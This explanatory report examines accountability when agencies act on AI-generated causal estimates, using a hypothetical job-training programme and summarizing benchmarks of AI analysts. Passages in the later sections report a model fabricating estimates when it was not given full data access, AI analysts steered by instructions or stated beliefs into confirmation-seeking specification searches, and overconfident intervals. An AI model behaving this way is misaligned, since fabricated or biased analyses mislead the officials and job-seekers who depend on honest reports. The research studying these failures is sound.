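# Accountability when organizations act on AI-generated causal claims

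## Causal claims and accountability: the basic concepts

A causal claim is a statement that one thing changes another, or would change it if someone acted. Companies and public agencies rely on such claims when they decide what to do, such as that a price cut raised sales, that a new shift pattern would reduce accidents, or that a training course gets people into work. Trained statisticians and economists used to carry out most of the analyses behind these claims. AI systems can now do the whole analysis, from choosing the data and method to writing the report, and managers act on the result. Accountability concerns who must explain and justify such an action afterwards, and to whom. The concepts for judging the claim come from statistics and economics, while public administration, law and philosophy provide those for judging the people who acted on it.

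### The training programme

A hypothetical public employment agency offers job-seekers a training programme and must decide whether to expand it. It will do so if training is estimated to raise the share of people who find work by more than 10 percentage points. The agency gives its records to an AI analyst, an AI system that chooses and runs a data analysis and writes up the result. Of 1,000 people who took the training, 64% found work, compared with 41% of 1,000 people who did not take it. The AI analyst reports an estimated effect of 23 percentage points, and the agency expands the programme.

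Someone then splits the same records by work history:

| | Trainees | Trainees who found work | Others | Others who found work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work | 800 | 560 (70%) | 200 | 130 (65%) | 5 points |
| No recent work | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 280 (35%) | 5 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 23 points |

The percentages in the AI report were all correct. But people with recent work find jobs more easily whether or not they train, and they make up 80% of the trainees and only 20% of the others. Among the untrained, 65% of people with recent work find jobs, against 35% of those without it, a difference of 30 points. Because the share of people with recent work is 60 points higher among trainees, 18 points of the trainees' advantage (60% of 30) have nothing to do with training. That leaves 5 points, well under the threshold, so the decision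 reverses. This reversal depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else that matters for finding work differs between trainees and others.

### Potential outcomes, confounding and the estimand

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the main formal frameworks, also uses a job-training programme as its illustration. In the potential outcomes framework, each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with training and Y(0) without it. The effect of training on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because each person either trains or does not, so analysts usually estimate average effects over groups instead. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), guidance for officials on evaluating public programmes, includes a plainer version of the same idea, "What would have happened anyway?", among its standard questions.

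Confounding arises when something influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. In the agency's records, the confounder is work history, which makes the programme look better than it is. *Labour by Design* (Hull, Kolesár and Walters, 2022), a survey of the work behind the 2021 Nobel prize in economics, points out that trainees tend to have less schooling and lower past earnings than other people. Confounding can therefore also make a helpful programme look harmful.

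*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalyses data from the National Supported Work programme, a well-known case from the United States. In the 1970s, the programme randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to training or to a control group. In the sample of men that researchers use most, training raised 1978 earnings by $1,794 on average. Replacing the control group with men from a national survey and comparing average earnings gives an apparent effect of −$8,497 with one survey and −$15,204 with another.

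The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate, and someone has to choose it before anyone calculates an effect. It could be the average effect over everybody, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], or the average effect on those who took part, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], where A = 1 marks the trainees. In the agency's case both are 5, because the effect is 5 in each group. If training instead added 2 points for people with recent work and 12 for the rest, the average over all 2,000 people would be 7 and the average over the trainees would be 4. An agency that meant to fill its new places with people without recent work would need the 12, which clears the threshold. All three figures would be correct, but they describe different groups. Since the agency is deciding about new places, it needs the effect on the people who would fill them.

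These definitions also assume that "training" means one thing and that one person's training does not affect other people's outcomes. The second assumption is doubtful in a labour market. If trainees take vacancies that other job-seekers would have filled, even a perfect comparison of the two groups overstates what a larger programme would add.

### Identification and estimation

Identification is the argument, including its assumptions, that the available data can reveal the causal effect. Estimation is the calculation of the effect and its uncertainty once the research design is fixed. The agency does not know what share of trainees would have found work without training. To estimate it, an analyst can assume that, among people with the same work history, trainees and others would have found work at the same rate without training. This assumption is called no unmeasured confounding, or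 unconfoundedness. The analyst also needs overlap, meaning that the data include untrained people comparable to every kind of trainee. Under these assumptions, the analyst can weight the untrained groups' employment rates of 65% and 35% by the trainees' mix of work histories, 80% and 20%, which gives 59%. The trainees' actual rate was 64%, so the estimated effect is 5 percentage points.

Both estimates also have a margin of error. The 95% confidence interval around the 5 runs from about −1 to 11, so the records do not quite rule out an effect just above the threshold, or no effect at all. The interval around the original 23 is narrower, from about 19 to 27, but this does not make 23 a more reliable estimate of the effect, because a confidence interval accounts for chance in who found work but not for confounding.

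Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) score identification and estimation separately in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, a set of test questions for AI analysts. They regard identification as the real intellectual work and estimation as largely technical. Their results support this view, since the AI model they tested named the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got every detail of the design right in only 38%.

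The agency cannot prove from its records that work history was the only confounder. Motivation or health might matter too. An analyst can look for signs of trouble, most commonly with a placebo test, which means running the same analysis on an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. Imbens and Xu ran theirs on earnings in 1975, before the men's training. The true effect is zero, and the experimental data gave roughly zero, but every method that relied on the survey comparison groups estimated a large negative effect. With one of the two surveys, several of the same methods had come close to $1,794 on the real outcome. They seem to have been right by luck, and without the experiment nobody could have known how close they were. The agency could run a similar check by comparing its two groups' employment some years before the programme, within each work-history group.

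Researchers would rather not depend on having measured every confounder, so they look for situations in which they understand why some people got the treatment and others did not. Four designs come up again and again:

- In a randomized trial, the agency draws lots for places. Trainees and others then differ only by chance, in measured and unmeasured respects alike, and the difference in their average outcomes estimates the effect.
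- A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in employment over time in districts that introduced the training with the change in districts that did not. It assumes that without the training the two sets of districts would have followed parallel trends.
- A regression discontinuity design needs a cutoff, for instance a rule that admits everyone who scores above 50 on an assessment of need. People just above and just below the line are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the line estimates the effect on people near it.
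- An instrumental variable is something that shifts participation and affects the outcome in no other way. If invitations mailed to a random half of job-seekers raise enrolment by 20 points and employment by 1 point, the effect of training is 1 divided by 0.20, or 5 points, for those who enrolled because of the letter.

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an overview of open problems in the field, says that randomization "remains the gold standard". The other designs can fail in ways that take local knowledge to spot. For example, trainees' earnings often fall shortly before they enrol, a pattern economists call Ashenfelter's dip. Hull and colleagues explain that part of the later rise is a recovery that would have happened anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the training's effect. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) makes the general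 point that a causal claim's credibility depends on the setting as well as the method. When an AI report names a respectable design, the reader therefore knows which assumption to check but still has to find out whether it holds in that setting.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticizes researchers who work on instrumental variables for their reluctance to face uncertainty in policy analysis. The invitation example gives this criticism some support. Even when the design works, it estimates the effect only for people whom a letter can persuade, so an agency that expands the programme to everyone on that basis is guessing about the effect on the rest.

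### Causal claims and predictions

A prediction is a statement about what someone will observe if things run their course. If all the agency knows about a person is that they took the training, 64% is the right forecast of their chance of finding work, and it may be very useful for planning next year's caseload. The forecast misleads only when a manager takes it as a reason to enroll more people, because enrolling a job-seeker does not raise that person's chance from 41% to 64%. The same confusion can distort the choice of whom to train, because a model that ranks job-seekers by their predicted chance of finding work will put people with recent work at the top, although they gain no more from training than anyone else.

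Questions about a particular past case are different from questions about average effects. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a bet in which you win $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly. You call heads and lose. Before the flip, your choice made no difference to your expected winnings, but given how the coin landed, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer. For the agency, an average effect of 5 points might mean that training got 5 people in every 100 into work and harmed no one, or that it helped 15 and kept 10 others out of jobs they would have found. Even a randomized trial can't distinguish between these possibilities without further assumptions. So "did the training get this woman her job?" is harder to answer than "does the programme work on average?", and people who complain or sue usually need an answer to the first question.

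### Accountability

The word "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, and AI researchers have widely adopted that definition. Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

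The definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and participation. If the agency posts the AI report on its website, it is being transparent, but no particular forum has to read the report and nobody has to answer questions about it. If the agency consults job-seekers before expanding, that is participation. Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, though Bovens adds that actors who expect questions will often adjust their plans beforehand. The actor must also face the possibility of consequences, even if none are imposed, and these can come from outside the forum. For example, an audit office that criticizes the agency's director may have no power to punish, but the parliament that reads the audit can put pressure on the minister.

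Suppose the audit office asks the director why the agency accepted 23 points without a breakdown by work history. To judge the answer, the office must make a causal claim about what would have happened if the agency had not expanded. As the forum, it can make the same mistakes in doing so as the AI analyst. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes "assigning causality and responsibility" in accountability.

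Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. The first two are weak objections to holding the AI analyst itself accountable, because the audit office can ask it why it left out work history and will get a fluent reply. The objection about sanctions is stronger, because the system owes the office nothing and has no post, money or reputation to lose. *Follow the Norm* (2026) warns that the more human such systems seem, the more readily users treat them as accountable persons.

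### Kinds of responsibility

If the agency paid for the expansion by closing a job-search service that worked better, and some job-seekers stayed unemployed for longer as a result, the question "Who is responsible?" would have several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest of these concepts. An actor has it if its conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. The company that built the AI model, the AI analyst, the employee who forwarded the report and the director who approved the expansion may all pass this test.

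Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. In *Role Responsibility*, Cane (2016) argues that in public institutions it depends on authority and power rather than on physical or mental capacity. On this view, a director who cannot follow the statistics still has the duties that come with the power to expand the programme.

Blameworthiness, which Porter and colleagues call moral accountability, requires more. The actor must have been a cause of the harm, been able to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. A reviewer who had ten minutes and no access to the data may not have been able to foresee the consequences.

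Legal liability depends on which body of law applies. For negligence in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Liability can fall on people and institutions but not on AI systems, which no legal system treats as legal persons. Porter and colleagues leave public law out of their scheme, which is a real gap for this example because public law governs much of what an employment agency does.

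In their account, causing a harm is necessary for both blame and liability but sufficient for neither. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not always coincide with causation, blame or liability. The director may have to explain the expansion to the audit office, and may lose the post over it, even though relying on the report was reasonable. An engineer who knew of a flaw in the model and kept quiet may deserve blame but never face a forum that can question them about it.

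### The actors

An AI-written analysis passes through several hands before anyone acts on it:

- The model developer trains the general-purpose AI model and determines much of how it handles data and doubt. It has probably never heard of the agency.
- The vendor builds the model into a data-analysis product, sells it to the agency and describes what it can do.
- The analyst is the employee who puts the question to the AI analyst, supplies the records and passes on the report. An employee who leaves work history out of the file has settled the result before the AI analyst starts.
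- The reviewer checks the report before the agency uses it, and may be a colleague, an outside expert or another AI system.
- The decision owner is the named person with authority to act on the analysis and the duty to answer for the action. Here that is the director.
- The people affected include the trainees, the job-seekers who lost the other service and the taxpayers who fund both.

This creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum, as an outsider, can rarely tell who contributed what, and there are rival ways of deciding who should answer. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), people harmed by someone's blameworthy action almost always become members of the forum, with the power to demand an explanation. But a job-seeker whose service closed could use that power only after learning that the closure was connected to an estimate of 23 points.

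## How AI systems produce causal claims and where errors enter

The employment agency gave its AI analyst a file of records. It could more easily have asked a chatbot whether training gets people into work, or asked an AI tool to summarize the published studies. All three requests produce a confidently worded paragraph, usually with a number in it, and a director who reads only that paragraph may not be able to tell whether it came from a chatbot's recall, a summary of studies or an analysis of data. The director needs to know which, because each fails in different ways.

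### Recall, summary and analysis

A chatbot that answers from memory uses no data about the agency's programme and produces no analysis that a reviewer could rerun. Its errors can also be biased in one direction. The Commonplace, a research newsletter, describes a new version of EconCausal, a standard set of test questions on economic cause and effect. Donggyu Lee and colleagues used this version to show that language models lean towards pro-intervention predictions and are less accurate on politically contested questions. Whether the state should pay for more training is one such contested question.

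Readers can check an AI-generated summary of studies only if they open the sources it cites. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, report that models invent fewer references when they can search the web, but that in roughly a quarter to a half of citations, the source exists and fits the topic but doesn't support the specific claim. Nesta, a British innovation charity, built a tool called Policy Atlas in which a language model rated each study's evidence from 1 (anecdotes) to 5 (a robust randomized trial with a large sample). After testing a model as judge, the team developed a more explicit scoring framework. Nesta warns that without such scoring, AI summaries can make different types of evidence look similarly authoritative. Even an accurate summary describes other people's programmes, so the agency would still have to argue that its job-seekers and local vacancies resemble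 those in the studies.

An analysis of the agency's own records avoids that problem but has several others. Such analysis is also becoming routine. In a survey of social scientists by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes oci-agent, a Netflix tool for estimating effects without an experiment. The tool has run more than 100 analyses a month there since June 2026.

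### From question to report

An AI analyst goes through much the same steps as a human one. At the agency, each step has its own typical error:

| Step | Typical error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The director asks whether to add places, and the AI analyst answers whether past trainees found work more often | The director |
| Estimand | It estimates the effect on past trainees, although the new places are for people without recent work | Whoever planned the new places |
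| Design | It compares trainees with others as if a lottery had chosen them | Caseworkers who know how people got their places |
| Data preparation | It counts everyone who left the register as employed, including people who moved away | The staff who keep the records |
| Estimation | It treats trainees from the same class as independent cases, so the interval comes out too narrow | A statistician who reads the code |
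| Interpretation | It reads "no clear effect" as "no effect" | A statistician who reads the full results |
| Report | It leaves out a failed placebo test | Someone with the complete log of the run |

The AI report that gave 23 points went wrong at the design step. Many of the people who could catch early errors like this one are not statisticians. A caseworker who knew that colleagues steered the most employable people into training could have recognized the problem with the 23 points without any mathematics, if someone had shown them the comparison. Mistakes in data preparation and estimation are often visible only in the code, which the director may never receive.

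### Controlling for something the training changed

The correction for work history may give the impression that more controls always make an analysis safer. Suppose the agency tells the AI analyst to adjust for everything in the file, and the file records whether each person had a job interview in the months after the course began. Interviews predict employment strongly, so the variable looks like a sensible control. The same 2,000 people then divide as follows:

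| | Trainees | Trainees who found work | Others | Others who found work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work, interview | 600 | 480 (80%) | 125 | 100 (80%) | 0 points |
| Recent work, no interview | 200 | 80 (40%) | 75 | 30 (40%) | 0 points |
| No recent work, interview | 100 | 60 (60%) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 0 points |
| No recent work, no interview | 100 | 20 (20%) | 500 | 100 (20%) | 0 points |

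When the AI analyst compares only people with the same interview record, trainees and others find work at the same rate in every row, and it reports that training does nothing. But training raises employment by 5 points in each work-history group by getting people interviews, and holding interviews constant removes that effect. Among people with recent work, 75% of trainees had an interview, against 62.5% of the others. An interview adds 40 points to the chance of a job, so the 12.5-point gap in interviews raises employment by 5 points.

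The estimate can even change sign. Suppose motivated people get interviews without help, and the course gets interviews for less motivated people too. Among people with interviews, trainees will then be less motivated on average than the others, so adjusting for interviews can make a helpful course look harmful.

Statisticians call this a post-treatment control. They usually guard against it by adjusting only for facts that predate the training, such as work history. An AI analyst can follow that rule only if the file contains dates or the record-keepers explain when they filled in each column.

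### How well AI models design a study

The 81% and 38% that Sawarni and colleagues reported come from 174 questions on 139 real datasets. They took 120 questions from 73 political science papers and 54 from three textbooks. For each one, the model GPT-5.3 received a causal question in plain language, a data file and a description of the variables. It had to return a complete research design, followed by an estimate and its standard error. A program then compared every part of the design with a reference answer:

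| Part of the design | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outcome variable | 96.0% |
| No post-treatment or other harmful controls | 94.3% |
| Design-specific details, such as the cutoff | 90.8% |
| Treatment variable | 87.4% |
| Broad strategy | 81.0% |
| All necessary controls included | 75.9% |
| Estimand | 74.7% |
| Every part | 37.9% |

Missing controls were a more common error than harmful controls, with 42 cases against 10. In two questions about parliamentary gender quotas and public-health spending, GPT-5.3 adjusted for nothing, although the reference design required adjusting for five earlier characteristics of each country. It also overlooked natural experiments. One study of men's attitudes to gender roles used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument for the share of sisters among a man's siblings. GPT-5.3 adjusted for other variables instead.

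The estimates were better than the designs, with a median error of 13.5%, and 83.3% of them fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. Only two of the 174 answers showed a clear effect in the opposite direction from the reference. But in about a fifth of cases, the model's answer and the reference answer differed on whether there was a statistically significant effect, which may worry a manager more than the other figures.

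The 38% figure somewhat understates GPT-5.3's performance. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, it chose the right strategy but called the estimand a "local" rather than a "conditional" average treatment effect. Many economists also use "local" for effects at a cutoff, so this is partly a difference in terminology. It contributed to the low share of fully correct designs for these questions, 11.4%. Sawarni and colleagues also accept only one reference design per question, although others may be defensible.

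Another 24 errors come from textbook questions about home visits and children's development. GPT-5.3 mistook an observational study for a randomized trial and adjusted for none of its 25 background variables, perhaps because the word "assignment" in the question misled it. These mistakes are serious, but they hardly affected the estimates. The home-visit questions are among 40 that require adjusting for measured confounders. GPT-5.3 named the right strategy for only 40% of them, but the median error of its estimates was 4%, lower than for any other non-experimental design. An agency that tested an AI analyst only by comparing its estimates with known answers would have rated it highly on these questions and been unprepared for a case like its own, where leaving out one control changes the estimate from 5 points to 23.

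*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models design studies without any data. The models read about a policy and its setting and proposed a study, and a grader compared the proposal with the design of a published study. The collection has 744 studies, but the main scores use only the 74 from 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 0.578 out of 1. It chose the correct type of design only 49.3% of the time. Always answering difference-in-differences, the design used in 42 of the 74 studies, would have been correct 57% of the time.

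Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a system that divides the work among several AI agents, including a critic. With STRIDES, GPT-5.1's overall score rose to 0.665, but its score for the type of design reached only 51.5%. Some other models got slightly worse at choosing controls. The models tested all date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. The grading is also strict in one respect, since a policy's background often allows several reasonable designs and the published study used only one or a few.

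### Estimation once the design is fixed

AI models do better when someone else has chosen the study design. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. With the three best agents, led by GPT-5.4, the new coefficient had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. These results are good by most standards, but an agency whose decision depends on a single coefficient would want fewer wrong signs.

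Netflix's oci-agent also leaves the design to a person, who writes a plan naming the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. An AI model then runs a fixed notebook of standard statistical tools, and the same model, acting as a critic, reviews the diagnostics. One diagnostic checks balance, which is whether the treated and untreated groups are alike on their measured characteristics after weighting. Another checks overlap and raises a warning if some people's estimated chance of treatment is below 10% or above 90%.

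Chou and colleagues first tested the tool on 231 simulated datasets from the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference competition, for which the true effects are known. Its errors were low compared with those of 44 competing methods, and its 95% intervals for the effect on the treated contained the true value about 95% of the time. The critic approved 192 estimates of the average effect on everyone and rejected 39. The approved estimates were significantly more accurate than the rejected ones.

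They then gave one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different amounts of help with ten of these datasets. With only the plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file, the model made up numbers that had no relation to the true effects. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effects in nine cases out of ten. An AI system can therefore invent an estimate even when a dataset is attached, and a reader may need the log to find out whether it ran any code.

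Chou and colleagues tested the tool on real data, using the National Supported Work records, known to economists as the LaLonde data, with the two survey comparison groups. They scored it on how close it came to the experimental result of $1,794. That figure is widely published, so a model might have memorized it. To check, they resampled the records, renamed the columns and shifted the trainees' earnings so that the true effect was no longer $1,794. If a model were reciting the published figure, its estimates would have stayed near it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the data in its prompt, its estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of the shift and almost never landed very close to $1,794. This is good evidence that the disguise prevented recitation. It is still unknown how much the model would rely on memory if it recognized the original data.

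On the disguised data, where the effect was $1,794, the full workflow had a median error of 19% (about $340) with one survey and 52% (about $930) with the other. When the model wrote its own code instead, the error was often larger than the effect. The critic rejected the harder comparison in 19 of 20 repetitions because the trainees and the survey men overlapped so little, and an agency may find that rejection more useful than the estimate.

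These tests don't cover the step where the agency's AI analyst failed. The competition data include every confounder, and in normal use a person lists the confounders in the plan, so the results are weak evidence about whether oci-agent would have identified work history as a confounder on its own.

In Netflix's own example, the company wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment made subscribers more likely to stay. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working without the notebook, ran a defensible regression and wrote a polished report. With the workflow, its estimate was only 25% as large. Chou and colleagues attribute the gap to early adopters, who differ from other subscribers. But the workflow also dropped people who were very unlikely or very likely to try the new offering, so it estimated the effect only for those who remained. That change may explain part of the gap, and there was no experiment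 to show which estimate was closer to the truth.

### Recognizing that the data cannot answer

An AI system should decline to estimate a causal effect when the data cannot reveal it. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this with fictional scenarios generated from a hidden causal model, each with a dataset and a story that describes the causes. On some questions, the only correct response is to decline to answer. The paper tested twelve AI models three times on each of two task sets, a realistic one with 100 tasks and a hard one with 200. The pass rates below cover tasks with a right or wrong answer, including those where the model should decline. The error score also covers numerical estimates and intervals, and lower is better.

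| Model | Pass rate, realistic exam | Pass rate, hard exam | Error score, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 0.73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% | 1.14 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 1.59 |

These are the newest scores among the tests described here, and they show fast progress on the hard exam. On that exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 21 points higher than GPT-5.5, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5.1's low score on the realistic exam is partly due to safety refusals by its provider. Leban and colleagues removed tasks that triggered such refusals before they drew up the hard exam.

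Every model worked out the causal structure from the story almost perfectly, but the models differed widely in judging whether the data could answer the question. The most common mistake was claiming that a causal effect could be identified when the structure did not support it, usually by relying on an instrumental variable. Models that got nearly every answerable question right still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

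Intervals were the weakest point for all twelve. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. If an AI report gave the agency's 5-point estimate an interval of 2 to 8, instead of −1 to 11, it would seem to rule out an effect above the threshold and to prove that the programme works, though the data support neither conclusion.

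### Project APE

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) is an AI system that chooses a research question, finds public data, writes and runs the code, and drafts a complete research paper. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab because most policies are never rigorously evaluated.

Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes a pipeline in which, as of February 2026, a person still had to answer set-up questions for each paper about the policy area and the identification method. Choosing a method before a research question reverses the usual order and may encourage the system to look for a policy that fits the method.

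According to a summary of its methodology, the Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* uses Claude Opus 4.6 for the main work and 11 models from seven providers to rank ideas, review drafts and audit the code. The project also scans for fabricated data, tests whether the results replicate and penalizes papers that fail. *HLER* (2026), which proposes keeping people involved in such systems, nevertheless associates APE's full automation with hallucinated hypotheses and limited feasibility checks.

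Finished papers enter a tournament against articles from two leading economics journals. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares them in pairs. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) lists the criteria as identification strategy, novelty, policy relevance, execution quality and scope. In February, the AI papers were winning 3.5% of their matches against human ones. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the papers' Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess, on 13 April. The average was 1,263 for 981 AI papers and 1,743 for 41 human papers. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 480 means the weaker side has about a 6% chance of winning.

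The judge has no record of any policy's true effect to check papers against, so a high rating means only that a language model rated the paper well on a list of editorial criteria. Zampa also found that AI papers scored better on heavily studied topics, while human papers showed no such pattern. If the judge simply preferred familiar topics, human papers should have scored better on them too. Zampa treats the result as suggestive because the sample included only 41 human papers. Job training is a heavily studied topic, so an AI system would probably write a convincing paper about the agency's programme even if the usual assumptions did not hold there.

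*Project APE* (2026), a catalogue entry on the system, quotes the project's warning that its papers have not been peer reviewed and "should not be used for evidence-based policy making". An official who finds one of the roughly one thousand papers through a search engine may not see that warning.

### Whether language models only repeat causal talk

Some researchers doubt that language models can reason about causes at all. On this view, the models are "causal parrots" that repeat the many causal statements in their training text but cannot work out an effect in a new case. Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues (2025), in *Causal MAS*, argue that pattern recognition often falls short when a task requires genuine causal understanding. As late as September 2026, Lotz and Wenzel wrote that prevailing scientific opinion largely denies that models can make causal arguments beyond simple formal inferences.

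The parrot view, that models only repeat what they have read, no longer describes what current models can do with data and tools. Such models should fail on new cases, but GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the hard exam in CausalDS, where the scenarios are new and the answers are hidden. In the test with the disguised job-training data, an older model's estimates followed the altered data rather than the published figure.

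It remains a fair warning about answers from memory, and Lotz and Wenzel's exception for formal inferences covers part of the CausalDS result. Each CausalDS story describes what influences what, so the model has to draw the right conclusions from that description. The AI analyst at the employment agency has no such description. If the records do not show whether caseworkers favoured motivated applicants, the analyst can learn this only from the people who work on the programme.

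## How one dataset can support opposite conclusions

Adjusting for work history cut the agency's estimate from 23 points to 5, but other analyses of the same records could give different answers. The agency's rule for expanding the programme sets a threshold of 10 points but does not define "finding work". The 5-point estimate counts any paid job, but an analyst could also defend counting only jobs that lasted at least three months. Suppose 52% of trainees found such a job, compared with 41% of similar people who did not train. The effect would then be 11 points, and under its rule the agency should expand the programme.

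### How choices multiply

A fork is an analytical choice with two or more defensible options. If the agency's analyst has four reasonable definitions of work, three follow-up periods, three comparison groups, four sets of control variables and two ways of handling missing records, that makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 specifications, or complete sets of choices about data, variables, model and test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) explain in *ForkSCOPE* that it can affect even an analyst who runs a single test, because a p-value may be invalid if the analyst chose the test after seeing the data.

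Before AI analysts existed, researchers studied the problem by recruiting many teams to analyse the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study that asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a later study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Such studies were rare because they took so much work. One in finance needed 164 teams and about 27 person-years, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026).

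### Disagreement without any steering

AI models can reach different conclusions from the same data even when nobody pushes them towards an answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that language models gave different results on the same task across runs with identical settings. It tested only one task on one dataset, but it sensibly recommends running the analysis many times, with models from at least two providers.

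In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI analysts, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One of their six questions was how trading volume had changed. Analysts that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both figures can be right because dollar volume also depends on the share price. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation in the answers. Of the 150 Claude analysts, 60 counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 analysts running on OpenAI's Codex. A company could therefore conclude that trading was growing or shrinking depending on which provider's product it had bought.

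Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the Claude analysts into agreement. Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of them to change their measure, but the spread of results hardly changed. Gao and Xiao next showed the AI analysts the five top-rated reports. Among those that converged on the same measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99%, mostly because they copied the reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The agency's director would therefore learn very little about the programme from agreement among AI analysts that had read each other's work.

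### Instructions that steer the result

Bertran and colleagues tested how much instructions can change an AI analyst's conclusions. Their AI analysts worked on three datasets, including the football one, with the quantity to estimate fixed in advance. Some instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, others as plausible, and some were neutral. Others told the AI analyst to look for supporting results, and the most extreme version encouraged it to try different specifications until it found them. Over 4,946 runs, the share of reports favouring the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset.

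An AI auditor that read the full transcripts passed 3,303 of the runs, or 67%. It rejected 21 to 23% of the runs with sceptical, neutral or favourable instructions and more than half of those with instructions to seek confirmation. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so most of the instructions' effect came from telling the AI to seek confirmation.

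In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) produced large differences in AI analysts' results by varying only the beliefs the analysts were given. They used four questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration affects support for welfare and whether coffee affects health. For each question, one group of analysts received a short paragraph stating one side's belief, and another group received the opposing belief. Both groups were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each analyst fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

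The two groups of AI analysts reported different and often opposite findings. On immigration, the gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. A smaller gap remained, which only the AI analysts' choices could have produced.

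The logs show that two AI analysts with opposing beliefs found nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration analyst took it as evidence of an effect, while the pro-immigration analyst suspected confounding between countries and planned further adjustments. Suspecting confounding is good practice, but an analyst who does so only when a result is unwelcome will end up with a biased set of results. The pro-immigration AI analysts as a group also used migration flows more often as their measure of immigration. Specifications that used flows tended to give positive effects, while those that used the share of foreign-born residents tended to give negative ones.

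Very little of this was visible in the results. A different AI model reviewed the 160 final reports and had to fail any analysis with an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), at similar rates for the two sides. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the reports, and 31 were passed by a majority of their three reviewers. Human and AI reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, much as a reader of a published paper would, but not the other 99 specifications. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

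### Why a stated belief sometimes changes nothing

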